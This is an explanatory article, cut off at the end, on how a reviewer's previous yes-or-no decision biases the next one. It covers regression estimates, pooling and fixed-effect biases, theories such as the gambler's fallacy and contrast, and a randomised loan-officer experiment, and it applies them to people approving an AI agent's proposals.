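# How earlier decisions bias the next one in repeated yes-or-no judgments

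## What a previous-decision effect is and how it is measured

A reviewer overseeing an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, often has to approve or reject the agent's proposals one at a time, in the order they arrive. Each decision should depend only on the merits of the proposal, so approving proposal 11 should not affect the decision on proposal 12. Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires also decide long series of cases, and researchers have found that one decision can shift the next, even when the two cases are unrelated. Most of the evidence comes from settings like these, without AI, so applying it to the review of AI proposals is an inference.

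The previous-decision effect is how much saying yes rather than no to one case changes the chance of saying yes to the next, with the merits of the next case held fixed. Dependence is negative if a yes makes the next yes less likely, so that decisions alternate more than the cases warrant, and positive if a yes makes the next yes more likely, so that decisions repeat more than the cases warrant. For example, if a reviewer would have a 52% chance of approving proposal 12 after rejecting proposal 11, but a 48% chance after approving proposal 11, the reviewer shows negative dependence of four percentage points.

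A previous-decision effect can be detected only from the order of a reviewer's decisions, not from the approval rate, which is the share of all cases the reviewer approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Those percentages would be the same whether the rejections came in clusters, at regular intervals or exactly where the merits called for them.

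### Position in the queue is a separate matter

A reviewer's position in a session can affect their judgments regardless of what they decided just before. For example, a tired reviewer may become more lenient or more severe late in a session. Anthropic measured an effect of position in a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt partway through each session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Because this compares few earlier prompts with many, it doesn't show whether the answer to the last prompt mattered.

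The best-known position effect comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won parole less often. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

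Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a different objection. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones. He simulated an unbiased judge who avoids starting any case that would overrun the session. Long cases, which more often end in approval, then become less common late in the session, and the simulated approval rate falls in much the same way as the real one. Adding a slight correlation between successive rulings (r = 0.10) hardly changed the size of the drop. A steep decline over a session is therefore poor evidence about dependence between neighbouring decisions.

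### The regression

The standard way to estimate the effect is to regress each decision on the one before it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, use this form for all three of their settings (asylum courts, loan reviews and baseball):

Y(t) = c + b × Y(t − 1) + controls + error

Here Y(t) is 1 if the reviewer says yes to case t and 0 if they say no, and Y(t − 1) is the same for the previous case. Without controls, the constant c is the chance of a yes after a no. The coefficient b is how much the chance of a yes changes if the previous decision was a yes rather than a no. The sign of b shows whether the dependence is positive or negative. For example, b = −0.04 means that a yes is four percentage points less likely after a yes than after a no. The controls are other factors that affect decisions, such as the features of the current case, the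 time of day and the reviewer's general leniency.

The same equation can include streaks, meaning two or more decisions in a row in the same direction. Chen and colleagues replace the single previous decision with the last two, which gives four possible histories (yes-yes, no-yes, yes-no and no-no). They then estimate how the chance of a yes after each of the first three histories differs from the chance after no-no.

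### From the coefficient to the share of reversed decisions

The reversal rate is the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the previous-decision effect. It is easier to grasp than a coefficient of −0.04, and Chen and colleagues derive it in a few lines.

Start from the regression without controls and write a for the approval rate. Averaged over many decisions, both Y(t) and Y(t − 1) equal a, so a = c + b × a, and therefore c = a × (1 − b). Now assume that without the effect the reviewer would still approve the same share a of all cases. Two gaps follow, for a negative b:

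- After a no, the chance of a yes is c, or a − a × b. That is too high by −b × a.
- After a yes, the chance of a yes is c + b, or a + b × (1 − a). That is too low by −b × (1 − a).

A share 1 − a of decisions come after a no and a share a come after a yes. Weighting each gap by its share gives the reversal rate R:

R = (1 − a) × (−b × a) + a × (−b × (1 − a)) = −2 × b × a × (1 − a)

If a reviewer approves half of all cases and b = −0.04, the chance of a yes is 52% after a no and 48% after a yes. Either way, it is two points from the 50% it should be. The share of decisions the effect reverses is R = 2 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. The same calculation applies to positive dependence, with the sign of b reversed.

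The two terms in the sum are equal, so the effect turns as many yeses into noes as noes into yeses. The share of decisions reversed also depends heavily on the approval rate. The product a × (1 − a) is largest at one half, so for a given b, the effect reverses the most decisions when a reviewer is moderate, with an approval rate near one half. At an approval rate of 90%, the same b of −0.04 reverses only 0.7% of decisions. In the data of Chen and colleagues, a coefficient of −0.033 for one group of asylum decisions corresponds to 1.6% of decisions reversed. The coefficient for one group of loan decisions, −0.08, is more than twice as large but corresponds to only 2.6%, because the approval rate there was further from one half.

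A reversal can correct a mistake the reviewer was about to make, so not every reversal adds a mistake. If the correct decisions are known, the net increase in the share of decisions that are wrong is M = (2g − 1) × R / (1 − 2R), where g is the share of decisions that are correct and R is the share reversed, estimated from a regression that includes the correct answer as a control. For a given R, this increase is larger for more accurate reviewers, because more of their reversals turn correct decisions into mistakes. If R is 2%, the share of wrong decisions rises by about 0.6 percentage points for a reviewer who is right 65% of the time and by about 1.7 points for one who is right 90% of the time.

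### Pooling lenient and strict reviewers creates false positive dependence

All of this presumes a sound estimate of b, and the two simplest ways of getting one both go wrong.

Suppose that half of the reviewers approve 90% of cases, the other half approve 10%, and none of them is influenced by the previous decision. In a sample of 1,000 decisions, 500 from each group, the lenient reviewers make 450 decisions that follow a yes, and 405 of those are also a yes. The strict reviewers make 50 decisions that follow a yes, and 5 of those are also a yes. In total, 410 of the 500 decisions that follow a yes are also a yes, or 82%. Of the 500 decisions that follow a no, 90 are a yes, or 18%. The regression would give b = +0.64 even though no reviewer is biased, because a decision that follows a yes is more likely to come from a lenient reviewer.

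Differences that wide do occur. Chen and colleagues note that two judges in the New York asylum court granted fewer than 10% of claims in a period when three others granted over 80%. Much smaller differences can also distort the estimate. Pooling two reviewers who approve 60% and 40% of cases produces a false b of +0.04, which would almost exactly cancel a true effect of −0.04. A position effect within a single reviewer's session can also look like positive dependence. An unbiased reviewer who approves 50% of cases in the first half of a session and 90% in the second will say yes about 76% of the time after a yes and 57% after a no.

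Economists have known for decades that a past event may either change a person's chances of the same event happening again or only reveal what those chances already were. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) examines this problem for accidents, work and unemployment.

### Subtracting each reviewer's own average creates false negative dependence

Subtracting each reviewer's own average from their decisions removes the differences in leniency. Giving each reviewer a separate constant in the regression (a "fixed effect") is equivalent. Both methods also push b downward.

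This happens because the average includes the decisions being studied. If a reviewer makes three yes and three no decisions in random order, the other five decisions for any given yes include two yeses, so the next decision has a 40% chance of being a yes. For any given no, the other five include three yeses, so the chance is 60%. The difference of −0.20 arises only because the list is short and its number of yeses is fixed.

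In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved the general result. For n independent decisions with a constant chance of a yes, the share of yeses after a yes minus the share after a no averages −1/(n − 1) over many such sequences, whatever the approval rate. This average is −0.20 for six decisions, −0.04 for 26 and about −0.01 for a hundred. A group of unbiased reviewers with 26 decisions each would therefore appear to have the effect worked through above.

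Their smallest example uses three flips of a fair coin. In six of the eight possible sequences, at least one flip follows a head. The share of heads among the flips that follow a head is 0 in three of these six sequences, ½ in one and 1 in two, so the average share is 5/12 rather than ½.

Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, gave exact expressions for the error in regressions of this type, which does not vanish as reviewers are added if each contributes only a short sequence of decisions. Hausman and Pinkovskiy (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, show where the error comes from. Subtracting a reviewer's average also subtracts a little of every chance fluctuation in the series, including those that affected earlier decisions. This creates a negative link between each decision and the one before, roughly inversely proportional to the length of the series.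 Hausman and Pinkovskiy propose calculating the error and solving for the coefficient that would have produced the observed one.

Pooling all sequences removes the false negative dependence when every reviewer is equally lenient, but it brings back the false positive dependence when leniency differs. Chen and colleagues therefore control for the reviewer's record in other cases and, where the series is long enough, the number of yeses among the last five decisions. Both averages leave out the present decision, so controlling for them does not force b below zero. They measure leniency imprecisely, so some false positive dependence may remain, which makes a negative estimate more credible. The team also ran the regressions with a constant for each reviewer and got similar but more negative coefficients, as the theory predicts.

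### When b counts as a bias

Even a correctly estimated b is only an association between neighbouring decisions. It measures a bias if the merits of neighbouring cases are unrelated, or if the regression controls for them.

This condition can easily fail when an agent makes the proposals. Suppose the reviewer rejects proposal 11, the agent sends back a repaired version as proposal 12, and the reviewer correctly approves it. Over many such pairs, a no tends to precede a yes, and b turns negative even though the reviewer has made no mistake. An agent that has misunderstood its task may instead send a run of bad proposals, and a careful reviewer who rejects them all will show a positive b. Chen and colleagues argue that most non-random orders are of this second type, because quality tends to drift slowly, so they would hide negative dependence rather than create it. That is reasonable for a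 queue of asylum claims but less safe where a rejection changes what arrives next.

Shuffling the cases makes the merits of one unrelated to the merits of the next. Researchers who cannot shuffle look for a queue that nobody arranges by merit. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, an electronic system assigned cases in sequence, and the officers could not influence it. The researchers also tested whether repayment rates differed by the time of day the loans were decided, because a difference would have pointed to a hidden pattern in the queue.

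Shuffling a small fixed set of cases can make an acceptance less likely right after another acceptance, even if earlier decisions have no influence. As with the six decisions above, this happens because fewer good cases remain once one has gone by. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. Up to 1/29, or 3.4 points, of that difference could arise because every order contained the same 30 proposals.

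Measuring the merits of each case avoids this problem. Li and Ding fit a statistical model that estimates each proposal's quality from its ratings across all the batches, with separate terms for the previous rating, for first place in a batch and for how strict the rating model was in that batch. After controlling for quality, an acceptance still lowered the chance of another for all three rating models. Quality here is only as the rating model judged it. An outside standard, such as the tracked location of a pitch or the repayment of a loan, allows a stronger conclusion, because any b other than zero then reflects mistakes. The merits must still be measured precisely. Glöckner points out about the parole data that controlling for a variable recorded in rough categories, such as the severity of an offence, may not remove all of its influence.

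## Theories of why one decision affects the next

Even if a regression controls fully for the merits of the cases, b can differ from zero for several reasons. For example, a reviewer may expect good and bad cases to alternate, or may judge each case by comparison with the last. Some explanations predict negative dependence and others positive. Many also make different predictions after a given pair of earlier decisions, so the last two decisions help distinguish the explanations better than the last one alone. In a pair such as no-yes, the second decision is the more recent.

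### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after one outcome of a random process, the other becomes more likely. It follows from a more general mistake, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the "law of small numbers" in 1971. People expect even a short sequence to contain each outcome in roughly its long-run proportion. Someone who expects about two heads in every four coin flips will think, after two heads, that the next flip is more likely to be tails.

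People act on this belief even when they have something to lose. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) describes an experiment by Gold and Hester with a coin that had a red and a black side. The experimenter reported a sequence of flips that ended in four reds. Each student then chose between 70 points for sure and a gamble that gave 100 points if the next flip matched their assigned colour. Of the 29 students assigned red, 24 took the sure points, compared with 8 of the 30 assigned black. When another group spent 24 minutes on word puzzles before the same flip, the difference shrank, with 18 of the 32 assigned red and 13 of the 29 assigned black taking the sure points. If reviewers think about cases as these students thought about coins, a longer gap between two cases should weaken the previous-decision effect.

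Lotteries provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In New Jersey, people who picked the winning three-digit number split a fixed share of the day's bets, so unpopular numbers paid more. Rabin cites data from Terrell (1994) in which numbers that had won within the previous week paid an average of $349, against $260 for numbers that had not won in the previous eight weeks. The $349 average comes from only eight draws, but payouts were also above average for numbers that had last won two to eight weeks earlier. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, also found the law of small numbers in two experiments with incentives.

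### From a mistaken belief to a wrong decision

Rabin's model of the gambler's fallacy, published in its final form in 2002, describes a person who thinks outcomes are drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, which holds each outcome in its long-run proportion. The person therefore believes that each good outcome makes the next one less likely, when in reality the outcomes are independent. The fallacy is stronger when N is smaller, and the person's belief approaches the truth as N grows. The model also assumes that the person believes the urn returns to its original contents after every two draws. Rabin calls this assumption highly artificial, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

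Chen and colleagues extend the model to decisions and let the urn refill after three draws instead of two. The reviewer in their model assumes every earlier decision was correct, so a yes counts as a good case drawn from the urn. Suppose the urn holds ten cases, half of them good. After a yes, the reviewer thinks four of the remaining nine are good, so their estimate of the chance that the next case is good falls from 1/2 to 4/9. The estimate is 3/8 after two yeses and 5/9 after a single no.

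The reviewer then looks at the case and forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, which the model calls a signal. Suppose the signal is accurate with probability 0.6 and otherwise random, with an even chance of being favourable. A good case then gives a favourable signal 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) and a bad case 20% of the time. If p is the chance the reviewer expected beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the belief that a case with a favourable signal is good:

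belief = 0.8 × p / (0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

With a signal that is accurate with probability 0.9, the same calculation uses 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 0.8 and 0.2. The results are:

| Reviewer | Expected chance beforehand | Belief after a favourable signal, accuracy 0.6 | Belief after a favourable signal, accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy, after a no | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| No fallacy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
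| Fallacy, after a yes | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Fallacy, after two yeses | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Suppose the reviewer approves a case only if this belief is at least 0.78. With the weaker signal, an unbiased reviewer approves the case, but a reviewer with the fallacy rejects it if the previous decision was a yes. With the stronger signal, the mistaken expectation is just as large, but the evidence outweighs it, so both reviewers approve the case regardless of the previous decision.

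A real reviewer's impressions vary in strength, so earlier decisions can change the outcome only in borderline cases. In this urn, one earlier yes multiplies the odds that the next case is good by 4/5, and two multiply them by 3/5, however strong the evidence. With a bar of 0.78, one yes therefore reverses the decision only if an unbiased reviewer would have put the probability that the case is good between 0.78 and 0.82. After two yeses, the range extends to about 0.86.

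Chen and colleagues give a shorter formula for the belief, [μS + (1 − μ)α] × P / α. Here μ is the accuracy of the signal, S is 1 if the signal is favourable and 0 if not, α is the true share of good cases, and P is the chance of a good case that the reviewer expects before seeing the signal. When P differs from α, the result is not a true probability, because the formula uses the unbiased reviewer's estimate of how common each signal is. For example, it gives 1.06 after a no and a favourable signal of accuracy 0.9. The result still rises with both the expectation and the signal, so it can serve as a score to compare with a threshold.

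### Why the order of the last two decisions matters

A reviewer who believes in such an urn must also estimate when it was last refilled. Chen and colleagues assume that the reviewer thinks the present case is equally likely to be the first, second or third draw since the refill. In the urn of ten, the expected chance of a good case is then 0.44 after two yeses, 0.48 after a no then a yes, 0.52 after a yes then a no, and 0.56 after two noes. The more recent decision has more influence because the urn may have been refilled between the two, in which case only the later one counts.

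Not every version of the fallacy makes this prediction. *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models people who expect the average of the whole sequence to correct itself. In one example, an urn starts with one ball for heads and one for tails. After each draw, the ball goes back with an extra ball of the opposite kind. The chance of heads is then 1/4 after two heads, 3/4 after two tails, and 1/2 after one of each in either order. If a reviewer's decisions follow this version, a no followed by a yes has the same effect on the next decision as a yes followed by a no. The paper also studies a version in which people look only at the last few outcomes.

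The gambler's fallacy can even lead people to expect a streak to continue. Someone who thinks that luck evens out quickly will find a long streak hard to attribute to luck, and may conclude that its source is unusually good. Suppose there are three equally common types of financial analyst, who succeed in a quarter, half or three quarters of all years. After two straight successes, the chance that an analyst is of the best type is 64%. An investor who treats each analyst's results as draws without replacement from an urn of four years would put it at 75%.

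Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, develop this idea for sources whose quality may change. In their model, a person who is unsure how good the source currently is can expect short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue. A reviewer who receives every proposal from one AI agent might therefore lean towards rejecting the next proposal after two good ones, but towards approving it after ten. The model describes how people predict random signals, so applying it to reviewers is an inference.

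### Contrast effects

A contrast effect makes a case look worse after a good one and better after a bad one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reader who has just finished a great book and so holds the next one to a higher standard. They also cite Hartzmark and Shue's finding that investors were less impressed by a company's earnings if unrelated companies had reported good earnings the day before.

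The contrast theory's predictions after two decisions depend on how many earlier cases the reviewer compares with the present one. If the reviewer uses only the case just before it, yes-yes and no-yes should lower the chance of a yes equally, and yes-no should have the same effect as no-no. If the case before that also matters, but less, the theory predicts the same order for the four sequences as Chen and colleagues' urn model.

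Contrast depends on how good the previous case looked, and the yes-or-no decision is only a rough measure of that. An excellent case and a barely acceptable one both get a yes, but the next case should look worse after the excellent one.

### Anchoring and assimilation

Other mechanisms pull a judgment toward the last one and so create positive dependence. In anchoring, a value the reviewer considered earlier, such as the last score they gave, pulls the new score toward it. Suppose a reviewer scores cases out of 100, approves those that get at least 60, and unknowingly gives the last score a weight of 10%. A case that deserves 58 then gets 60.2 and is approved if the last score was 80, but gets 56.2 and is rejected if it was 40. The score before last has only an indirect effect, through its small influence on the last one. Chen and colleagues mention studies of small samples of judges reading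 invented cases, which suggest that anchoring plays some part in court decisions.

Assimilation means judging a case as more like the one before it than it is, whether or not the judgment is a numerical score. Experiments on perception have found both assimilation and its opposite, contrast, sometimes in the same judgments. *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies* (Treisman and Williams, 1984) reviews a study by Holland and Lockhead in which people judged the loudness of ten tones and were told the right answer each time. Their judgments shifted toward the previous tone but away from the tones two to five places back.

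In another experiment that Treisman and Williams review, people heard one of two slightly different tones on each trial and called it loud or soft, without feedback. They tended to repeat their last answer, but for a given last answer, they were less likely to say "loud" if the last tone had been the louder one. The previous response and the previous stimulus therefore had opposite effects. If reviewers behave the same way, the two effects could partly cancel, because good cases usually get a yes. The value of b could then be near zero even though both effects are real.

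### A bar that moves

Signal detection theory, a standard account of such judgments, assumes that a person says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Treisman and Williams propose that each response shifts the criterion. The shift starts at size Δ and shrinks by a fixed amount δ with each trial until it reaches zero. The criterion therefore equals its usual level plus the sum of all remaining shifts. The model allows a yes either to lower the criterion, which makes another yes more likely on the next trial, or to raise it, which makes another yes less likely.

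Treisman and Williams fitted the model to an older experiment by Howarth and Bulmer, in which ten people reported every four seconds whether they had seen a faint flash of constant brightness. They detected it about half the time, and a yes made another yes more likely. The best fit was Δ = 0.276 and δ = 0.068, measured in standard deviations of the evidence, so the last response moved the bar by 0.208 and the one before by 0.140. From the last two responses alone, the fitted model predicts that people say yes about 64% of the time after yes-yes, 53% after no-yes, 47% after yes-no and 36% after no-no.

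In one experiment, eleven students listened for a tone in noise. Seven heard the same faint tone on every trial, and six of them tended to repeat their last answer. For the other four, in each block the researchers analysed, the tone faded out over the first few trials and the rest contained only noise, though nobody told the students this. Three of these four tended to alternate their answers. The remaining student in each group showed no dependence between successive answers.

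The theory uses two short-term processes to explain why people sometimes repeat their last response and sometimes switch. One adjusts the bar for saying yes to changes in how often signals seem to occur. After a yes, a signal seems more likely, so the bar falls. The other keeps responses as informative as possible. Someone who says yes to everything conveys no information, so a run of yeses can raise the bar. Because the theory allows both directions, the sign of b alone cannot refute it. Its more distinctive prediction is that the effect of a response fades over the next few trials.

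### Keeping yeses and noes in balance

A reviewer may have a limit or target for the number of yeses, even if nobody has imposed one. Suppose a reviewer plans to approve five of ten cases. After one yes, four approvals remain for nine cases, and after two yeses, three remain for eight. These fractions are the same as in the urn of ten, but here they describe a plan rather than a mistaken belief about the cases. After one yes and one no, four approvals remain for eight cases, whichever decision came first. A quota therefore makes the number of recent yeses matter, but not their order. Chen and colleagues point out one exception, a reviewer whose memory is so poor that only the last decision counts toward the quota.

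Learning how strict to be can produce a similar pattern. A reviewer may believe that about half of all cases deserve a yes without knowing what standard would produce that rate. After several yeses in a row, they infer that their standard is too low and raise it. Again, the order of past decisions shouldn't matter unless the reviewer gives recent ones more weight. The effect should also fade with experience. Replacing one no with a yes raises the reviewer's approval rate by ten percentage points over ten cases, but by only a tenth of a point over a thousand. Learning is therefore a plausible explanation for a new reviewer but a poor one for an experienced judge. It is even less plausible for an umpire, because the rules of baseball already define the strike zone.

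In narrow bracketing, people divide a continuous flow of cases into short periods, such as days, and try to balance their decisions within each period. Simonsohn and Gino (2013) proposed this explanation for scores in business school admissions interviews. Under this theory, the reviewer responds to the average of the day's earlier decisions, regardless of their order. The effect should start afresh each morning, unlike the effect of a quota for the whole year, so yesterday's last decision should not influence today's first.

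### Reviewers who worry about how a streak looks

A reviewer may understand randomness but answer to people who don't. If a manager or the public would see five approvals in a row as a sign of leniency, a reviewer who cares about their opinion has a reason to break the streak. This theory predicts the same pattern after two decisions as if the reviewer, rather than the observers, had the gambler's fallacy. The effect should grow with scrutiny and disappear if nobody else sees the order of the decisions.

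Reviewers may also dislike being harsh or generous twice in a row. Chen and colleagues suggest that this preference could come from the gambler's fallacy, because someone who underestimates how often streaks happen by chance will see a short streak as unfair. The preference shouldn't affect decisions that have no consequences for any applicant.

### The predictions compared

Each explanation predicts how the chance of a yes after three of the possible histories compares with the chance after no-no:

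| Explanation | After yes-yes | After no-yes | After yes-no | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy (urn that refills) | Much lower | Lower | Slightly lower | Weaker when the evidence is clear |
| Gambler's fallacy (whole average corrects itself) | Much lower | Lower | Same as no-yes | Last decision matters less as the sequence grows |
| Contrast with the last case only | Lower | Same as yes-yes | No change | Stronger after an excellent case than after an adequate one |
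| Contrast with the last two cases | Much lower | Lower | Slightly lower | Stronger after an excellent case than after an adequate one |
| Anchoring on the last score | Higher | Almost as high as yes-yes | Almost no change | Stronger after a very high or very low score |
| Moving bar, if a yes lowers it | Much higher | Higher | Slightly higher | Fades over the next few cases |
| Moving bar, if a yes raises it | Much lower | Lower | Slightly lower | Fades over the next few cases |
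| Quota | Much lower | Lower | Same as no-yes | Depends on the number of yeses so far |
| Learning where to set the bar | Much lower | Lower | Same as no-yes, unless recent decisions count more | Fades with experience |
| Narrow bracketing | Much lower | Lower | Same as no-yes | Starts afresh each day |
| Catering to observers | Much lower | Lower | Slightly lower | Stronger under scrutiny |

Assimilation produces the same pattern as anchoring if only the last case matters. The most useful comparison is between decisions that follow a no and then a yes (no-yes) and those that follow a yes and then a no (yes-no). Researchers have made this comparison with court records and umpires' calls. If a yes is less likely after no-yes than after yes-no, then a simple quota, narrow bracketing and the basic form of learning are all poor explanations. Distinguishing between the several that remain requires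 the predictions in the last column.

Real behaviour may not follow any of these patterns closely. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, collected 21,975 sequences in which people tried to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, and tested how well different methods predicted the last flip from the first seven. Guessing 50% every time gave an average squared error of 0.250, the models of Rabin and of Rabin and Vayanos gave 0.249, and the best possible prediction gave 0.243. The models therefore achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement over guessing 50%, and the Rabin and Vayanos model did similarly on umpires' calls.

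Longer streaks did not always produce stronger reversals either. People wrote heads 48% of the time after three heads in a row, but only 44% of the time after heads, tails, heads. Decisions that depart somewhat from the pattern expected from the gambler's fallacy are therefore weak evidence against it.

### Why decisions alone cannot separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast

The gambler's fallacy and contrast can lead to the same decisions for different reasons. After approving an excellent proposal, a reviewer influenced by the gambler's fallacy expects the next one to be worse before opening it. Under contrast, the reviewer has no such expectation, but the next proposal looks weak by comparison once they read it. They may reject a borderline proposal in either case. Telling reviewers that the cases are unrelated might correct the false expectation without stopping the comparison.

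Chen and colleagues propose adding the quality of the previous case to the regression:

Y(t) = c + b₁ × Y(t − 1) + b₂ × Q(t − 1) + controls + error

Here Q(t − 1) is a continuous measure of how good the previous case was. In the simple urn model, only the last decision matters, so b₂ should be zero. If there is a contrast effect, a better previous case should lower the chance of a yes on the current one, even when comparing only previous cases that got a yes, so b₂ should be negative.

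This test fails if the gambler's fallacy works as Rabin and Vayanos describe. Their more general model replaces good and bad outcomes with a continuous signal s, measured from its average. For a source of constant quality, the person expects the next signal to be

E(s) = −α × (s₁ + δ × s₂ + δ² × s₃ + …)

where s₁ is the last signal, s₂ the one before, and so on. From coin sequences that people made up in an earlier experiment, they estimate α at about 0.2 and δ at about 0.7. After a case 10 points above average, with average cases before it, the person expects the next to be 2 points below average. After a case 20 points above average, they expect it to be 4 points below. The better the last case was, the worse the next one should be, which is also what contrast predicts. A negative b₂ therefore fits both explanations.

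A b₂ of zero is also inconclusive, because researchers usually measure the quality of a case imperfectly, and the reviewer's decision may better reflect how good the case seemed to them. If so, b₁ captures most of the contrast effect, leaving little for b₂. The gambler's fallacy can also produce a contrast effect itself, because someone who expects a poor case may see the next one as poorer than it is.

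Separating the gambler's fallacy from contrast requires evidence of what reviewers expect before they see a case. Gold and Hester's students chose before the coin landed, so they had no new outcome to contrast with the earlier reds, and their choices must have come from an expectation. In an equivalent experiment with cases, reviewers would estimate how likely each case is to deserve a yes before opening it. If their estimates fell after a yes, that would be direct evidence of the gambler's fallacy. If their estimates stayed the same but their decisions still alternated more than the cases warranted, contrast would be a more likely cause.

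## Experiments in which the order of cases was randomised

When researchers randomise the order of cases, the cases themselves are unlikely to explain a negative b. In the experiment closest to ordinary professional work, loan officers in India approved or rejected complete loan files. Laboratory experiments are more common, but their participants mostly judge shapes, sounds or faces, and take only seconds over each.

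### The loan-officer experiment

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited loan officers from several Indian commercial banks to study how pay affects loan screening. Chen and colleagues later tested whether officers' previous decisions affected their next ones, using a subset of the original data that the first team had chosen before anyone ran such a test. This subset contains 9,168 decisions by 188 officers, who had worked in banking for about ten years on average.

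In each session, an officer reviewed six real applications for small-business loans on a computer, in a random order that the officer could not change. Banks had already processed the applications. A file counted as good if the bank had made the loan and the borrower had not defaulted, and as bad otherwise. The researchers told the officers that the files came in random order from a large pool, about two-thirds of it good, and that the officers' decisions would affect their own pay but no actual loan. The officers had no quota or time limit.

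The researchers assigned one of three pay schemes at random. The table shows the pay per file in rupees and how much the chance of an approval changed, in percentage points, when the previous decision was an approval rather than a rejection. Moderate officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions under the same scheme.

| Pay scheme | Approving a good file | Approving a bad file | Rejecting a file | Approval rate | Effect, all officers | Effect, moderate officers |
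|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | 81% | −8.1 | −22.5 |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | 68% | +1.0 | −5.3 |

Under flat pay, the effect reversed 2.6% of all decisions and 9% of those by moderate officers. Its direction is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 percentage points for all officers and about 10 to 35 for moderate ones. Moderate officers made only a quarter of the decisions under flat pay, so the estimate for them rests on roughly 280 decisions.

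Paying officers for accuracy reduced the effect to almost nothing in the full sample and to about 5 points among moderate officers. If pay made no difference, gaps this large between the pay schemes would arise by chance about 7% of the time for all officers and 4% for moderate ones. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that pay matters.

The files were hard to judge. Officers approved 78% of the good files and 62% of the bad ones, and were right 64% of the time. Approving every file would have been about as accurate, because 65% of the files were good. When the evidence is this weak, a previous decision can easily influence the next one. For the same reason, that influence reduced accuracy only slightly. The formula for added mistakes given earlier puts the reduction at less than one percentage point for officers on flat pay.

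Flat pay is also a strange condition, because every rejection cost the officer 20 rupees. Officers still rejected 19% of files, perhaps out of professional habit, or because each would receive a document stating their overall accuracy, which their bank might see. Some may have rejected a file occasionally just to feel or look diligent, which would produce negative dependence without any belief about streaks. Such rejections should have little to do with the quality of the files, but the correlation between approval and loan performance was 0.29 under flat pay, almost the same as under the other two schemes (0.28 and 0.32).

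The design makes several other explanations unlikely. Nobody outside the experiment would see the order of the decisions, so officers had no reason to avoid streaks for the sake of appearances. No applicant gained or lost anything, so officers also had little reason to alternate between being harsh and generous.

The data also give some evidence against a contrast effect. Officers scored each file's quality as well as deciding on it. With the previous decision held fixed, the previous file's score did not reliably predict the next decision. Such a result is usually inconclusive, but it deserves more weight here because the officers making the decisions scored the quality themselves.

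### Time, education and experience

Officers who spent longer on a file relied less on the decision before it. The fitted equation, which pools the three pay schemes, implies an effect of about −13 points when the officer viewed the file for one minute, −7 points at two minutes and −2 points at the average viewing time of three and a half minutes.

The effect also appears weaker among officers with more experience or education, though the evidence is less firm. The estimates imply an effect of about −6 points for an officer with one year in banking and almost none for one with ten. The effect was −2.5 points for officers without a postgraduate education. For those with one, the estimate was slightly positive but could easily be zero. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level.

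Education, experience and viewing time were not assigned at random, so other differences between the officers or the files could explain these results. The results also don't show that experienced officers understand randomness better. Chen and colleagues point out that an experienced officer may have the same mistaken expectation as a new one but learn more from the file, or believe they do.

The result for viewing time is ambiguous in another way. An officer who spends four minutes on a file, rather than one, has more evidence about it but has also let more time pass since the last decision. Either could weaken the effect of that decision.

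### The last two decisions

The loan officers were less likely to approve a loan after yes-no than after no-yes, the opposite of what the urn model favoured by Chen and colleagues predicts. Compared with decisions after two rejections, approval was 7.5 percentage points less likely after two approvals, 6.9 points less likely after yes-no and 3.2 points less likely after no-yes. The difference between the last two figures is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

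Among moderate officers, the reductions were larger, at 16.5, 9.6 and 8.3 points, and the last two did not differ significantly. The number of recent approvals mattered to these officers, but the order of those approvals made little difference. A quota would produce this pattern, and so would the version of the gambler's fallacy in which people expect the average of the whole sequence to correct itself.

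The second of these is plausible here. An officer who knew that two-thirds of the pool was good might well have expected four good files among the six. The officer would then expect two good files among the remaining four after approving the first two, but three after approving one and rejecting the other, in either order. Nobody asked the officers what they expected, so this is a guess. Chen and colleagues argue against a quota. They reason that officers should have been more inclined to set themselves a target when they were paid for accuracy, but the effect was weakest then.

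### Sessions with a fixed number of good files

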